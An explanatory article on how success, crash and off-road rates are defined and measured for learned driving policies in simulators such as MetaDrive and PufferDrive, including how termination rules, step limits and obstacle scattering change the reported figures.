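# Success, crash and off-road rates for learned driving policies, and their use in simulators with scattered obstacles

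## Driving policies, test episodes and simulators that scatter obstacles

A driving policy is a function that turns a car's observations into steering, throttle and brake commands. A learned policy, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on recorded driving or from practice in a simulator, rather than from hand-written rules. Researchers test such a policy by letting it drive one simulated car, the ego vehicle, through many scenes. A scene is one road layout with its traffic, obstacles, start and destination. An episode is one run of the policy through one scene.

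Three rates summarize the results of such a test. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle reaches its destination. The crash rate is the share with at least one collision of the kinds counted, and the off-road rate is the share in which the ego vehicle leaves the drivable area.

Driving policies are tested in simulation because an unfinished policy is too dangerous for public roads. Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) gave that reason in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, which introduced the simulator PGDrive. They also criticized existing simulators for having too few maps and running too slowly. CARLA, the best known, had about ten hand-designed towns and ran at about 25 simulation steps per second on a PC. A policy trained on so few towns can learn those towns and little else. PGDrive generates as many road networks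 as the user asks for and runs at up to 500 steps per second without rendering images. Largely the same group then built MetaDrive, the main example here. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) describes how they kept the generated roads, added maps and traffic from real recordings, and gave up photorealistic images to keep the simulator fast.

### How a policy learns to drive

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error. After every driving step, the simulator returns a number called the reward, which is positive for progress along the route and negative for ending in a crash. The learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward. The main results on PGDrive and MetaDrive come from the algorithms proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from the policy's most recent driving, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses older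 stored experience.

Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's driving. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns to output the action the expert took in each recorded situation. Li and colleagues trained one such baseline on about 36,000 steps of human driving recorded in MetaDrive, where the human success rate was 97%.

Each method has a weakness that matters on a road full of obstacles. Recorded driving contains few accidents and may be biased towards particular places, road layouts or weather, as Li and colleagues noted in the PGDrive paper, so a cloned policy is seldom trained on the situations that matter most. A reinforcement learning policy does encounter these situations during training, but it does so by causing them.

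These simulators mostly serve research on learning algorithms. The MetaDrive paper set up four benchmarks: driving in unseen generated scenes, driving in unseen recorded scenes, driving among obstacles under a safety constraint, and driving in dense traffic where 20 to 40 cars learn at once. DI-engine, an open-source toolkit for reinforcement learning, includes MetaDrive among its documented environments. MetaUrban, a related simulator for movement along sidewalks, uses the same scene numbering as MetaDrive and has a setting for object density.

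### How PGDrive and MetaDrive build a scene

MetaDrive builds a scene with four software components that run in a fixed order. A Map Manager supplies the road, a Traffic Manager adds other vehicles, an Object Manager scatters obstacles, and an Agent Manager places the ego vehicle.

The road comes from an algorithm called Block Incremental Generation, which both simulators share. Its raw material is seven types of road block: straight, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-intersection and four-way intersection. Each type has its own range of parameters, such as lane width, number of lanes and curvature. Each block also has one or more sockets, short stretches of straight road where another block can dock; a T-intersection has three, a roundabout four. The algorithm then works as follows:

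1. Pick a block type at random, with equal chances for all types, and draw its parameters at random.
2. Choose one socket on the new block and one on the existing network, and rotate the new block until the two fit together.
3. Check whether any lane of the new block crosses the existing network. If none does, attach the block and go on to the next.
4. If there is a crossing, throw the block away and try another, up to a fixed number of tries.
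5. If every try fails, remove the block attached last and continue from the smaller network.

The procedure stops when the map has the requested number of blocks. Users can also write the sequence of block types themselves. For example, they can specify five curves, so that maps differ only in the shape of the curves.

In PGDrive, the traffic density D is the number of vehicles per lane per 10 metres. The simulator places vehicles at D × L × X / 10 randomly chosen spawn points, where L is the total length of road in metres and X is the average number of lanes. At the paper's default density of 0.1, a 600-metre network with three lanes therefore starts with 18 vehicles. MetaDrive has a setting of the same name, but its developers warn on the *Environments* page of its documentation that the value has no obvious relation to the number of vehicles.

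On generated maps, the other cars react to traffic using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets each car's acceleration from its own speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Added rules cover lane changes and emergency stops. In trigger mode, MetaDrive's default, the cars stand still until the ego vehicle comes near. In respawn mode, they start driving at once, and the simulator returns each one to a spawn point after it reaches its destination. The mode affects comparisons between policies. In respawn mode, a slow policy reaches an intersection later than a fast one and meets different cars there, even in the same scene. Trigger mode reduces this difference because the cars wait for the ego vehicle.

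MetaDrive can import maps and vehicle tracks from driving datasets such as Waymo's and Argoverse's. Unlike generated scenes, these recorded scenes offer a choice between log replay and reactive traffic. Under log replay, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and ignore the ego vehicle. Under reactive traffic, they start from their recorded positions and then drive by the IDM. Log replay preserves real human behaviour but causes some absurd collisions. In an example from MetaDrive's developers, the ego vehicle brakes where the recorded car kept going, and the car behind drives into it. With reactive traffic, the car behind stops. Li and colleagues used log replay in their own experiments on Waymo scenes, so a crash in those experiments is not necessarily the policy's mistake.

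MetaDrive's Object Manager scatters cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles at random over the road, on both generated and imported maps, to force lane changes and sudden braking. The `accident_prob` setting, between 0 and 1, controls their density. It belongs to the safety environment, but a code example in the documentation also passes it to the ordinary environment, with a value of 1. Whether a scene has obstacles is therefore a separate choice from whether hitting one ends the episode, and a paper has to report both.

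### One episode from start to finish

An episode begins with a reset, in which the simulator loads a scene, puts the ego vehicle at its starting position and gives the policy a first observation. In the MetaDrive benchmarks, that observation is a list of numbers with three parts.

The longest part of the policy's input holds 240 distances, like those from a laser scanner sweeping the car's surroundings. Each gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction as a fraction of the 50-metre range, so 0.6 straight ahead would mean an obstacle 30 metres away. A few more numbers give the car's steering, heading and speed, and its distance to the left and right edges of the road. The rest give the relative positions of the next checkpoints on the route, which are 50 metres apart on average.

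The 240 distances don't indicate whether an obstacle is a cone or a car. A broken-down vehicle and a slow one look the same in a single reading, and only the change from one step to the next distinguishes them. The policies in the PGDrive paper also observed the positions and headings of the four nearest traffic vehicles.

The policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. PGDrive multiplies the first by 40 to get the steering angle in degrees. The second controls the throttle if it is positive (up to 460 horsepower) and the brake if it is negative (up to 355 horsepower), so the policy cannot apply both at once. For example, outputs of 0.25 and −1 steer the car by 10 degrees and apply the brake fully.

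The simulator then moves the world forward by 0.1 seconds, which MetaDrive does in five physics steps of 0.02 seconds, and returns a new observation. This loop repeats until the episode ends. At 80 km/h, the top speed in the MetaDrive paper, the car travels about 2.2 metres between decisions. It would reach a stationary obstacle at the edge of the sensor's range in 2.25 seconds, so the policy has about 22 decisions in which to brake or steer around it.

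With every observation, the simulator returns the reward and a record of whether the car has just hit a vehicle or an object, left the road, reached its destination or run out of time. Researchers compute the success, crash and off-road rates from these records.

### What ends an episode

MetaDrive's two main environments for a single car treat collisions differently. The generalisation environment, which researchers use to test policies on unfamiliar roads, ends the episode at the first crash. The safety environment sets `crash_vehicle_done` and `crash_object_done` to False, so the car drives on after a crash, and the simulator records a cost, which is a penalty separate from the reward. PGDrive's 2020 safety version already worked this way. In MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the developers explain that they wanted to study driving in extremely dangerous surroundings,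 and that ending episodes so often makes training too hard.

| Event | Generalisation environment | Safety environment |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the destination | ends the episode | ends the episode |
| Collision with a vehicle or obstacle | ends the episode | adds a cost, and the car drives on |
| Collision with a building | ends the episode | ends the episode |
| Leaving the road | ends the episode | ends the episode, unless the user changes a switch |
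| Step limit, where there is one | cuts the episode off | cuts the episode off |

The entry for leaving the road in the safety environment is an inference. In the code MetaDrive publishes for version 0.4.3, leaving the road ends an episode if the `out_of_road_done` switch is on. The developers list leaving the road among the normal endings, and the only exceptions they name for the safety environment are crashes into vehicles and objects. Leaving the road should therefore still end an episode there, though anyone comparing published results would do well to check the switch in the code behind them.

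Suppose a cone stands in the ego vehicle's lane. One policy drives through it, incurs a cost and still reaches the destination, so the episode counts as a success with a crash. Another swerves and misses the cone but puts its wheels over the edge of the road, which ends the episode as a failure without a crash. In the generalisation environment, both episodes would have ended within a few metres of the cone.

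Counting crashes also takes more care in the safety environment. Each record describes only one time step, so a researcher who reads only the last step of an episode will miss any earlier collision. In the generalisation environment, a crash ends the episode, so it appears in the last step's record.

The last way an episode can end is by reaching the step limit. MetaDrive marks such an episode as truncated rather than terminated, because nothing in the scene ended the drive. The timeout rate is the share of episodes that end this way, without arrival, crash or road departure. The limit varies. MetaDrive's *Configuration* has no limit in the base settings that all environments share, and a start-up log from version 0.4.1.2 also shows none, but one from version 0.4.3 shows 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving. Testing requires a limit because some episodes would otherwise never end. In an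 example from the documentation, a car that receives neither steering nor throttle sits still until the episode ends at the limit of 500 steps. A policy that has learned to stop in front of a barrier and wait would also sit there until the limit.

Other simulators have different rules for ending an episode. In highway-env, a lightweight simulator, `offroad_terminal` is False by default, so a car that leaves the road can keep driving. Unlike MetaDrive, MetaUrban does not end an episode at a collision, according to its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*. In Emerge Lab's PufferDrive, a car that reaches its goal jumps back to its starting position by default and drives again. Crash and off-road rates from different simulators are therefore hard to compare without knowing their termination rules.

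### Scene seeds, training seeds and chance within an episode

Computers generate random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Papers on driving policies use the word "seed" for two different things.

A scene seed is the number from which the simulator generates a scene. In MetaDrive, the settings `start_seed=0` and `num_scenarios=200` define scenes 0 to 199. A reset with a given seed loads that scene, and a reset without one normally picks a scene at random. With the relevant options on, the seed determines not only the road but also the number of lanes, their width and the model of the ego vehicle. When MetaDrive's developers sampled 50 seeds with these options on, they got 50 different lane widths and five types of car. A seed identifies a scene only together with the other settings. For example, seed 7 with three blocks and seed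 7 with five blocks are different maps, although they may share a stretch of road. For imported recordings, the seed is the recording's position in the dataset.

A training seed fixes the randomness in one training run, including the network's initial weights, the actions the policy tries and the order of the training scenes. Each seed yields a different policy, even when the algorithm, settings and scenes are identical. Li and colleagues repeated their single-car experiments with five training seeds, as they had for PGDrive. Testing one of the resulting policies in a thousand more scenes gives a better estimate of how well that policy drives, but no information about how well a policy trained with a sixth seed would drive.

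The same policy can get different results in the same scene. PPO and SAC both train policies that assign probabilities to actions, and a tester can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. MetaDrive can also add noise to its sensors. With either source of randomness on, a policy may pass a row of cones in one run and clip the last cone in the next. If both are off and the traffic and physics repeat exactly, a second run will reproduce the first.

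## What the success rate measures

The success rate is an average of ones and zeros. Number the test episodes from 1 to N, and let aᵢ be 1 if the ego vehicle reaches its destination in episode i and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

success rate = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N

In the MetaDrive paper, Li and colleagues define the success rate as "the ratio of episodes where the agent arrives at the destination". Every episode has the same weight, whether its route is 100 metres long or a kilometre. A car that leaves the road five metres before its destination scores zero, as does one that never sets off. The definition does not specify how near the car has to get or what may happen to it on the way, and other researchers have set different rules for both.

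### Why not report the total reward?

Reinforcement learning scores each episode by the sum of its rewards. In the PGDrive paper, Li and colleagues chose not to use this total to compare policies across scenes, because it varies drastically with road length and traffic density, which differ from scene to scene.

MetaDrive's reward function shows how much road length affects the total reward. At each step, the car earns one point per metre gained along its lane, plus a speed bonus of 0.1 times its speed divided by 80 km/h. Arrival adds 10 points, and a crash or road departure subtracts 5. Because a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the speed bonus adds up to about 0.045 points per metre at any speed (a faster car gets a larger bonus per step but takes fewer steps). The total is therefore roughly 1.045 times the metres driven, plus the final 10 or minus the final 5.

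Suppose a policy completes a 200-metre route and earns about 219 points. If the same policy crashes halfway along an 800-metre route, it earns about 413 points, almost twice as many, because the route is longer.

Real recordings show the same spread. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) replayed human drives in 1,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset as an upper bound for the policies it tested. Every replay counted as a success, but the average reward was 106.67 with a standard deviation of 95.23. The reward also grows with distance along the route, so much of that spread presumably comes from differences in the recordings' length.

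The success rate removes this problem of scale, but it still depends on road length, because a longer route gives the policy more chances to fail. A policy with a 2% chance of failing in each 100 metres will complete about 96% of 200-metre routes and 85% of 800-metre routes. Success rates are therefore only comparable between policies that drove the same scenes, or at least scenes of similar length and difficulty.

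### What counts as arriving

MetaDrive's termination code checks for arrival separately from every other condition, so it can mark arrival, road departure and any kind of crash as true in the same step. In the safety environment, a car that reaches its destination is therefore recorded as having arrived whether or not it hit a cone on the way.

Even where a crash ends the episode, the car can reach its destination and hit another vehicle in the same step. The reward code checks for arrival first, so the car still receives the full 10 points. In MetaUrban, the corresponding code gives the arrival reward only if the car is not also off the road.

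A car may need very little driving skill to reach its destination. In MetaDrive's *Demonstration on MultigoalIntersection*, the script applies full throttle and no steering at every step, with both settings that end an episode after a crash switched off. The log records that the episode ended because the car arrived, and it would record the same reason if the car had hit something on the way.

The original benchmark for the CARLA simulator, from 2017, counts an arrival as a success only if it happens within a time limit. NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark that Codevilla and colleagues introduced in 2019, requires the car to arrive without a collision. A policy that hits things on the way to its destination can therefore score well on a benchmark that measures only arrival but poorly on NoCrash.

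Away from roads, there may be no lane or route for the car to complete, so the goal is a circle on the ground. *TADPO* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains policies to drive over open terrain with slopes, ditches and obstacles. It scores an episode as "1 if the vehicle reaches the goal within radius r, 0 otherwise", but gives no value for r. If obstacles stand near the goal and r is large enough, the car can succeed without passing the last of them. The criterion doesn't include collisions, although the training reward penalizes them.

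Published rates sometimes show that an episode can count as a success even if the car leaves the road. One policy that Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) reached its destination in 88% of the Waymo scenes and left the drivable area in 16%. These add up to 104%, so at least 4% of the episodes must have included both. The replayed human drives succeeded in every scene but left the drivable area in 2%. Either the cars drove on after leaving the road, or the simulator recorded both events in the same final step.

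### One hundred episodes, several success rates

Suppose a policy drives 100 test episodes in a safety environment. It arrives at its destination without touching anything in 70 episodes and arrives after touching a cone in 12. It leaves the road in 8 and reaches the step limit in the remaining 10.

| Rule for counting | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival, whatever the car touched on the way | 82 of 100 | 82% |
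| Arrival without touching a cone | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Arrival, with timed-out episodes left out | 82 of 90 | 91% |

The first rule is MetaDrive's. The second applies the NoCrash principle to cones, and it depends on whether a light touch counts as a crash. Moving the policy from the safety environment to the generalisation environment would have about the same effect as the second rule, because the 12 episodes with a cone would end when the car hit it. The success rate would fall by 12 percentage points even though the policy drives the same way.

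The third rule is a mistake, but it is easy to make when there is no step limit. MetaDrive's documentation includes an example of a stationary car with the limit switched off. After 999 steps the episode was still running, and the simulator had signalled neither an ending nor a timeout. Such an episode has no aᵢ for the formula, so averaging only over episodes that have ended leaves the stationary cars out of the result. A policy that stopped in front of every difficult obstacle and completed the easy routes could then score close to 100%.

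Under a step limit, a stationary car counts as a failure, but so does a car that is too slow to finish in time. Li and colleagues list a limit of 1,500 steps, or 150 seconds of driving, for the SAC policies in the MetaDrive paper. Suppose a cautious policy averages 20 km/h on a 600-metre route, which takes 108 seconds, or 1,080 steps. It succeeds with a limit of 1,500 steps, but with the 1,000-step limit in MetaDrive version 0.4.3 it times out some 45 metres before its destination. With a limit of 500 steps, it would have to average more than 43 km/h to succeed.

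The limit therefore sets a minimum average speed, which is higher on longer routes if the number of steps is fixed. That is a reasonable requirement, but it means a low success rate can come from slow driving as well as bad driving. The timeout rate helps to separate the two. In the example, a longer limit would leave the success rate at 82% if all ten timed-out cars were stuck, and could raise it to at most 92% if all ten were just slow.

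### Route completion

The success rate counts a car that almost finishes its route as zero, the same as a car that never starts. Researchers therefore often also report route completion, which is the fraction of the planned route that the car drove, averaged over all episodes.

The average distance covered can distinguish between policies with the same success rate. Wu and colleagues compared their own method with others, including DAgger and PPO, on eight test routes with obstacles. DAgger is a form of imitation learning in which an expert supplies the correct actions for situations that the learner gets itself into. The DAgger and PPO policies both had a success rate of zero, but the DAgger policy had learned far more of the task. It covered 83% of the distance to the goal on average, while the PPO policy covered only 25%, at an average of about 0.5 metres per second.

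However, route completion cannot replace the success rate. Wu and colleagues tested their policy on a real two-tonne vehicle in 12 runs among traffic barrels and reported an average completion of 0.71, but no success rate. The vehicle could have arrived in none of the runs, if each ended about 71% of the way along, or in as many as eight, if the other four ended early. In the 100-episode example, the average could be anywhere from 82% to almost 100%, depending on where the 18 failed episodes ended. It would also not distinguish the 12 arrivals that touched a cone from the 70 clean ones.

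Success rate and route completion can conflict. Keswani and Bhattacharyya define route completion as the distance the agent drove divided by the length of the recorded human trajectory. To replay a human drive, the simulator copies the vehicle's position, heading and speed from the recording, a method *ScenarioNet* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes for recordings converted to run in MetaDrive. Route completion should therefore be 1 in every replayed scene, but it averaged 0.82 on Waymo and 0.91 on nuPlan, while the success rate was 1.00 on both.

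That study therefore can't have required a measured completion close to 1 to count as arrival. Keswani and Bhattacharyya take their definition of success from ScenarioNet and say only that the agent "successfully reaches its destination", without specifying a distance.

The reported standard deviation of completion is 0.35, which suggests that a minority of scenes had a completion near zero, rather than all scenes falling somewhat short. Values between 0 and 1 that average 0.82 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.38, and they reach it only if 82% of scenes score 1 and the rest score 0. Recordings in which the human driver hardly moved would produce this pattern. A car waiting at a red light for the whole recording starts practically at its destination, so the simulator could count it as having arrived before it had covered any distance.

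This explanation is a conjecture, but datasets seem to contain such scenes. Li and colleagues illustrate ScenarioNet's filter by selecting recordings in which the ego vehicle moves more than 10 metres. Without such a filter, a policy that does nothing could succeed in some scenes, and every policy's success rate would include a few successes that required no driving.

Short recordings would also explain why the CPO policy's completion on Waymo averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation of 1.76. Values between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard deviation above 0.44, so some values must lie far outside that range. If the human moved one metre and the policy drives 30, the ratio is 30, and a few such scenes can dominate the average. On nuPlan, the CPO policy's completion averaged 0.96, higher than the human's 0.91, although the policy failed to arrive in 21% of scenes. Wu and colleagues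 avoid this problem by dividing the car's greatest progress towards the goal by its initial distance from the goal, which can't exceed 1.

### Good driving that fails, bad driving that succeeds

If barriers and a broken-down van block every lane, a careful driver would stop and wait. A policy that does so fails under all the criteria above and scores zero, the same as one that drives into the van. If 5% of the scenes in a test set are impassable, a policy can exceed a 95% success rate only by pushing through the obstacles, where the simulator allows that.

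Running a strong reference driver on the same scenes helps to estimate this ceiling. Wu and colleagues paused the simulation while three planners computed each move, which gave the planners as much time as they needed. On eight routes with extreme slopes, all three had a success rate of 0.88, or seven out of eight, and an average completion of 0.96. All three probably failed on the same route. A learned policy that completes six of the eight, as theirs did, may therefore be only one route short of what is achievable, rather than two.

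A car can drive dangerously and still count as a success. If it cuts in so close that the vehicle behind has to brake hard, but hits nothing and reaches its destination in good time, it succeeds in MetaDrive. It would also succeed under NoCrash's stricter rule, because there was no collision.

Whether a policy's mistake causes a collision depends partly on the traffic. Reactive traffic can brake to avoid the collision, while under log replay the same manoeuvre may end in a crash, which means a failure if crashes end the episode. Keswani and Bhattacharyya used reactive traffic, so their success rates may include arrivals that were possible only because other vehicles braked. To identify these, a tester would also have to record the smallest gap to another vehicle, for example, or how hard the others had to brake.

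## What the crash rate and the off-road rate measure

Like the success rate, the crash rate and the off-road rate are averages of ones and zeros. Researchers differ on which contacts count as collisions and where the road ends, so two papers can use the same name for different measurements.

### What counts as a crash

In the MetaDrive paper, Li and colleagues define the crash rate as the share of episodes with "crashing other vehicles", the same words they had used for PGDrive. Read literally, this definition excludes cones and barriers, so a policy that hits every cone on its route could have a crash rate of zero. It is unclear whether hitting a broken-down vehicle would count as a crash.

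The simulator's code defines a crash more broadly than the paper does. It has separate flags for contact with a vehicle, an object, a building, a sidewalk and a person, and it sets a general crash flag if any of them is on. MetaDrive's developers write in a code comment that this general flag "almost equals to crashing with vehicles". That is a fair description when the road has only traffic on it, but when the simulator scatters obstacles, the two definitions can give very different crash rates. If 4 of 100 episodes include a collision with a car and another 15 include only a collision with a cone or barrier, the crash rate is 4% under the paper's definition and 19% under the code's.

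The sidewalk flag switches on the general crash flag, but the termination code has no rule that ends an episode for touching a sidewalk. A car can therefore touch the sidewalk, drive on and reach its destination, even in the generalisation environment, as long as the simulator doesn't also classify it as off the road. The episode then counts as a success and, under the broad definition, also as a crash.

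Other simulators classify collisions differently. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) defines the collision rate for its PufferDrive tests as the share of episodes with at least one collision with another vehicle. CARLA separately counts collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and the "layout", which includes fixed objects such as light poles. Separate counts are more useful because readers can add them together, but can't recover them from a single combined rate.

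### Episodes, collisions, time steps and kilometres

Suppose two cars each complete a 600-metre route in the safety environment. One scrapes along a barrier for three seconds. The other clips three cones, each for one time step of 0.1 seconds.

| Unit | One long scrape | Three brief touches |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a crash | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Separate collisions | 1 | 3 |
| Time steps in contact | 30 | 3 |
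| Collisions per kilometre | 1.7 | 5 |

The two drives count equally in the crash rate, although the car that clips the cones has three times as many collisions and the scraping car spends ten times as long in contact. MetaDrive adds a cost of 1 for each time step of collision, so its total depends on the time in contact. The difference would disappear in the generalisation environment, because both episodes would end at the first touch.

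To count separate collisions, the tester has to join consecutive steps of contact with the same object into one collision. MetaDrive's documentation suggests summing the vehicle crash flags over all steps to find out how many cars the ego vehicle has hit, but that works only if every contact lasts one step. A car that stays in contact with another for 30 steps would appear to have hit 30 cars. The tester also has to decide whether a car that bounces off a barrier and touches it again half a second later has hit it once or twice.

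Collisions per kilometre account for routes of different lengths, but a reader can't calculate them from a crash rate without knowing how far the cars drove. A crash rate of 1% means one crash per 9 kilometres if the average episode covers 90 metres, and one per 90 kilometres if it covers 900 metres.

Even in the same unit, figures from different tests may not be comparable. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) cites a result for Gigaflow, an earlier system trained by self-play, in which one policy drives all the cars and learns in traffic made up of its own copies. In such traffic, Gigaflow drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or road departures. In Waymax, a simulator that starts from recorded Waymo scenes, it collided in 0.43% of scenes. Each recording lasts nine seconds. Even at a steady 108 km/h, a car covers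 only 270 metres in that time, so 0.43% is at least one collision every 63 kilometres or so. The two distances differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, and the difference must come from the tests. In Waymax, the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) instead of Gigaflow's own policy, and every scene starts wherever the recording starts.

When one policy drives several cars in a scene, researchers may average over cars instead of scenes, as Cornelisse and colleagues did. For example, if ten scenes have ten cars each and the only collision is between two cars, the crash rate is 2% when averaged over cars (2 of 100) and 10% when averaged over scenes (1 of 10).

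### Who caused the collision

Log replay can produce rear-end collisions that aren't the policy's mistake, so Cornelisse and colleagues report at-fault collisions separately from all collisions. The ego vehicle is at fault if, at impact, the other vehicle is in front of it and its own velocity points towards that vehicle. The rule comes from NAVSIM, another driving benchmark.

One policy trained by self-play alone. Others also received a penalty for straying from a small model that imitated human driving, which was trained on 10 minutes to 30 hours of recordings. The comparison was SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving. Each policy drove one car through 10,000 held-out Waymo scenes under log replay. The last column below is the difference between the two published rates.

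| Policy | All collisions | At fault | Not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 10 minutes of human data | 3.9% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Self-play with 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| SMART, 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

(A chart in the same paper gives 0.6% instead of 0.7% for the at-fault rate with 30 minutes of data.)

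The ranking of policies depends on which collisions are counted. Self-play alone has a lower collision rate than both SMART and the 10-minute policy when all collisions count, but a higher rate than both when only at-fault collisions count.

The policy trained by self-play alone probably has few not-at-fault collisions because of its speed rather than its driving skill. It finishes its episodes in 38 steps (3.8 seconds) on average, while the policies with human data take 64 (6.4 seconds), so there is less time for anyone to hit it. It also runs ahead of the recording, so the recorded car that would be right behind it is farther back.

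Log replay may also be a smaller part of the problem than MetaDrive's rear-end example suggests. Cornelisse and colleagues ran the 200 scenes in which the ego vehicle's path crossed the most other paths with log replay, and again with IDM traffic. For self-play alone, the collision rate was 8.7% under log replay (4.9 percentage points at fault) and 7.6% with IDM traffic (3.8 points at fault). The not-at-fault part was 3.8 points both times, even though the IDM cars could brake.

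One likely reason is that an IDM car reacts only to the vehicle ahead, so it can still drive into the side of an ego vehicle that crosses its path. Paths cross often in the 200 scenes. Reactive cars might help more in ordinary traffic, where more of the collisions may be from behind.

The fault rule also produces errors in both directions. If the ego vehicle cuts in too closely and the car behind hits it, the rule does not count the ego vehicle as at fault, because the other car is not in front. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures of their own policies in Waymax, and in 11% of them the ego vehicle had moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle had hit it from the side or behind. A replayed car may also swerve into the ego vehicle's path too abruptly for any driver to avoid it. The rule would usually count the ego vehicle as at fault, because the other car is now in front. The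 at-fault rate is therefore best read alongside the rate for all collisions, not as a corrected version of it.

### How hard the car hits, and how narrowly it misses

A tap in a car park and a head-on collision count the same in the crash rate. To tell them apart, Cornelisse and colleagues calculated how much each at-fault collision changed the ego vehicle's velocity, a common proxy for the risk of injury to the people inside:

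Δv = 1.1 × closing speed × m_other / (m_ego + m_other)

Here m is mass, the closing speed is the speed at which the two vehicles approach each other along the line between their centres, and the factor 1.1 allows for a slight bounce. If two cars of equal mass meet at a closing speed of 10 m/s, each has a Δv of 5.5 m/s.

The policy trained by self-play alone had 213 at-fault collisions in the 10,000 scenes, and a policy trained with human data had 62. The risk of serious injury rises substantially above a Δv of 15 mph (6.7 m/s). With self-play alone, 23.3% of the collisions exceeded that threshold, compared with 2.0% with human data. Severe collisions therefore fell from about 50 to about one, while at-fault collisions fell only by a factor of about 3.4, so the at-fault rate understates the improvement.

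However, the published mean and percentages can't describe the same set of collisions. The reported mean Δv for self-play alone is 2.10 m/s, but if 23.3% of collisions exceed 6.7 m/s and 61.6% exceed 5 mph (2.2 m/s), the mean must be at least 2.4 m/s. The drop in severe collisions is large enough that some error in the counts wouldn't erase it, but the reported fall in the mean, from 2.10 to 1.78 m/s, is less trustworthy.

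A car's Δv also understates the severity of a collision with a pedestrian. Cornelisse and colleagues assume 1,500 kg for a typical car and 75 kg for a pedestrian. With these masses, a car that hits a pedestrian at 30 km/h has a Δv of 0.44 m/s, just under the 1 mph (0.45 m/s) at which Waymo starts to report collisions. The pedestrian's velocity changes by 8.7 m/s. A severity measure for collisions with people would have to use the pedestrian's Δv.

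MetaDrive's object flag covers both cones and heavy, fixed barriers, so a crash rate for "objects" counts hitting either one equally. The formula would distinguish these collisions. A cone is so light that hitting one barely slows the car. With a heavy, fixed barrier, the mass ratio is close to 1, so almost the whole closing speed goes into Δv.

The crash rate doesn't count near misses. A car that passes a barrier at full speed with two centimetres to spare scores the same as one that slows down and leaves a metre. Cornelisse and colleagues saw this difference in their videos, where the policy trained by self-play alone drove through narrow gaps and the policies with human data waited for other cars to pass.

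A test from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge compares a policy's behaviour with recorded human behaviour, including the distance to the nearest object. On this test, self-play alone scored 0.680, and self-play with 30 minutes of human data scored 0.725. SMART scored highest, at 0.755, but collided more often than either, so keeping distances typical of humans does not guarantee that a policy avoids collisions.

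### What counts as leaving the road

Li and colleagues call the off-road rate the "traffic rule violation rate", but it covers only driving off the road. In PGDrive, lane markings are solid objects in the physics engine, and a car is off the road when one of its wheels touches the solid white line.

PufferDrive tests the whole car rather than the wheels, by checking whether a rectangle around the car crosses any line that marks a road edge. Waymax must also check more than the wheels or the centre of the car, because Sisask and colleagues report failures in Waymax where only the rear end hit the road edge. These made up 14% of the failures they examined, and in each one the car had been driving close to the edge and turned away from it too sharply.

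A car can leave the road by steering away from the edge, because its rear bumper sits behind the rear axle and swings outwards in a turn. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide, with 0.9 metres of bodywork behind the axle, is driving parallel to the edge with its side 5 centimetres from it. The car then turns away with a radius of 5 metres, measured at the middle of the rear axle. Its outer rear corner is √(5.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 5.97 metres from the centre of the turn, but starts only 5.9 metres from it sideways. The corner therefore swings out by about 7 centimetres and crosses the edge by 2. The rear wheels are on the axle, so they only move inwards. PGDrive's test does not count this as leaving the road, while PufferDrive's does. Real cars have rounded corners, so the rectangle representing the car may cross the edge even when no part of the car does.

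For recorded scenes, MetaDrive compares the car's position with the path of the recorded human driver. By default, it counts the car as out of the road if it is more than 4 metres from that path, regardless of where the road edge is. With lanes 3.5 metres wide, a car may therefore move over by one lane but not by two.

| Manoeuvre | PGDrive: wheels touch the line | PufferDrive: outline crosses the edge | MetaDrive, recorded scenes: over 4 m from the path |
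|---|---|---|---|
| Rear corner swings 2 cm over the edge | on the road | off the road | on the road |
| Two wheels cross the edge, 1 m from the recorded path | off the road | off the road | on the road |
| Car passes an obstacle two lanes over, on asphalt | on the road | on the road | off the road |

The third row matters for scenes with added obstacles. If the Object Manager blocks two lanes of a recorded road with barriers, the only way past may be outside the 4-metre limit, and a policy that safely takes that route still raises the off-road rate.

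MetaDrive's generated maps have no recorded path, and on these maps the termination, reward and cost code all call the same off-road test. The reward code also penalizes touching a sidewalk, but only if that test has not already classified the car as off the road. Sidewalk contact and leaving the road are therefore separate events in MetaDrive, at least under some settings, although they will often happen together.

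Whether a car stays on the road also depends on the simulated physics. In an example from MetaDrive's documentation, the same IDM driver makes it through a curve when wheel friction is 1.2 but slides off the road when it is 0.1. PufferDrive originally put no limit on friction, and in Sisask and colleagues' early experiments the cars took sharp curves at speeds impossible in reality. They added a friction limit, so a car that enters a curve too fast now runs wide. Without such a limit, an off-road rate can't include the departures that excessive speed would cause on a real road.

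### Episodes with both events

Because MetaDrive's flags are independent, one episode can count towards both rates. For example, a car that mounts a sidewalk has crashed under the broad definition and may also have left the road. A car can also hit a barrier and then slide off the road, and in the safety environment the two events may be many seconds apart.

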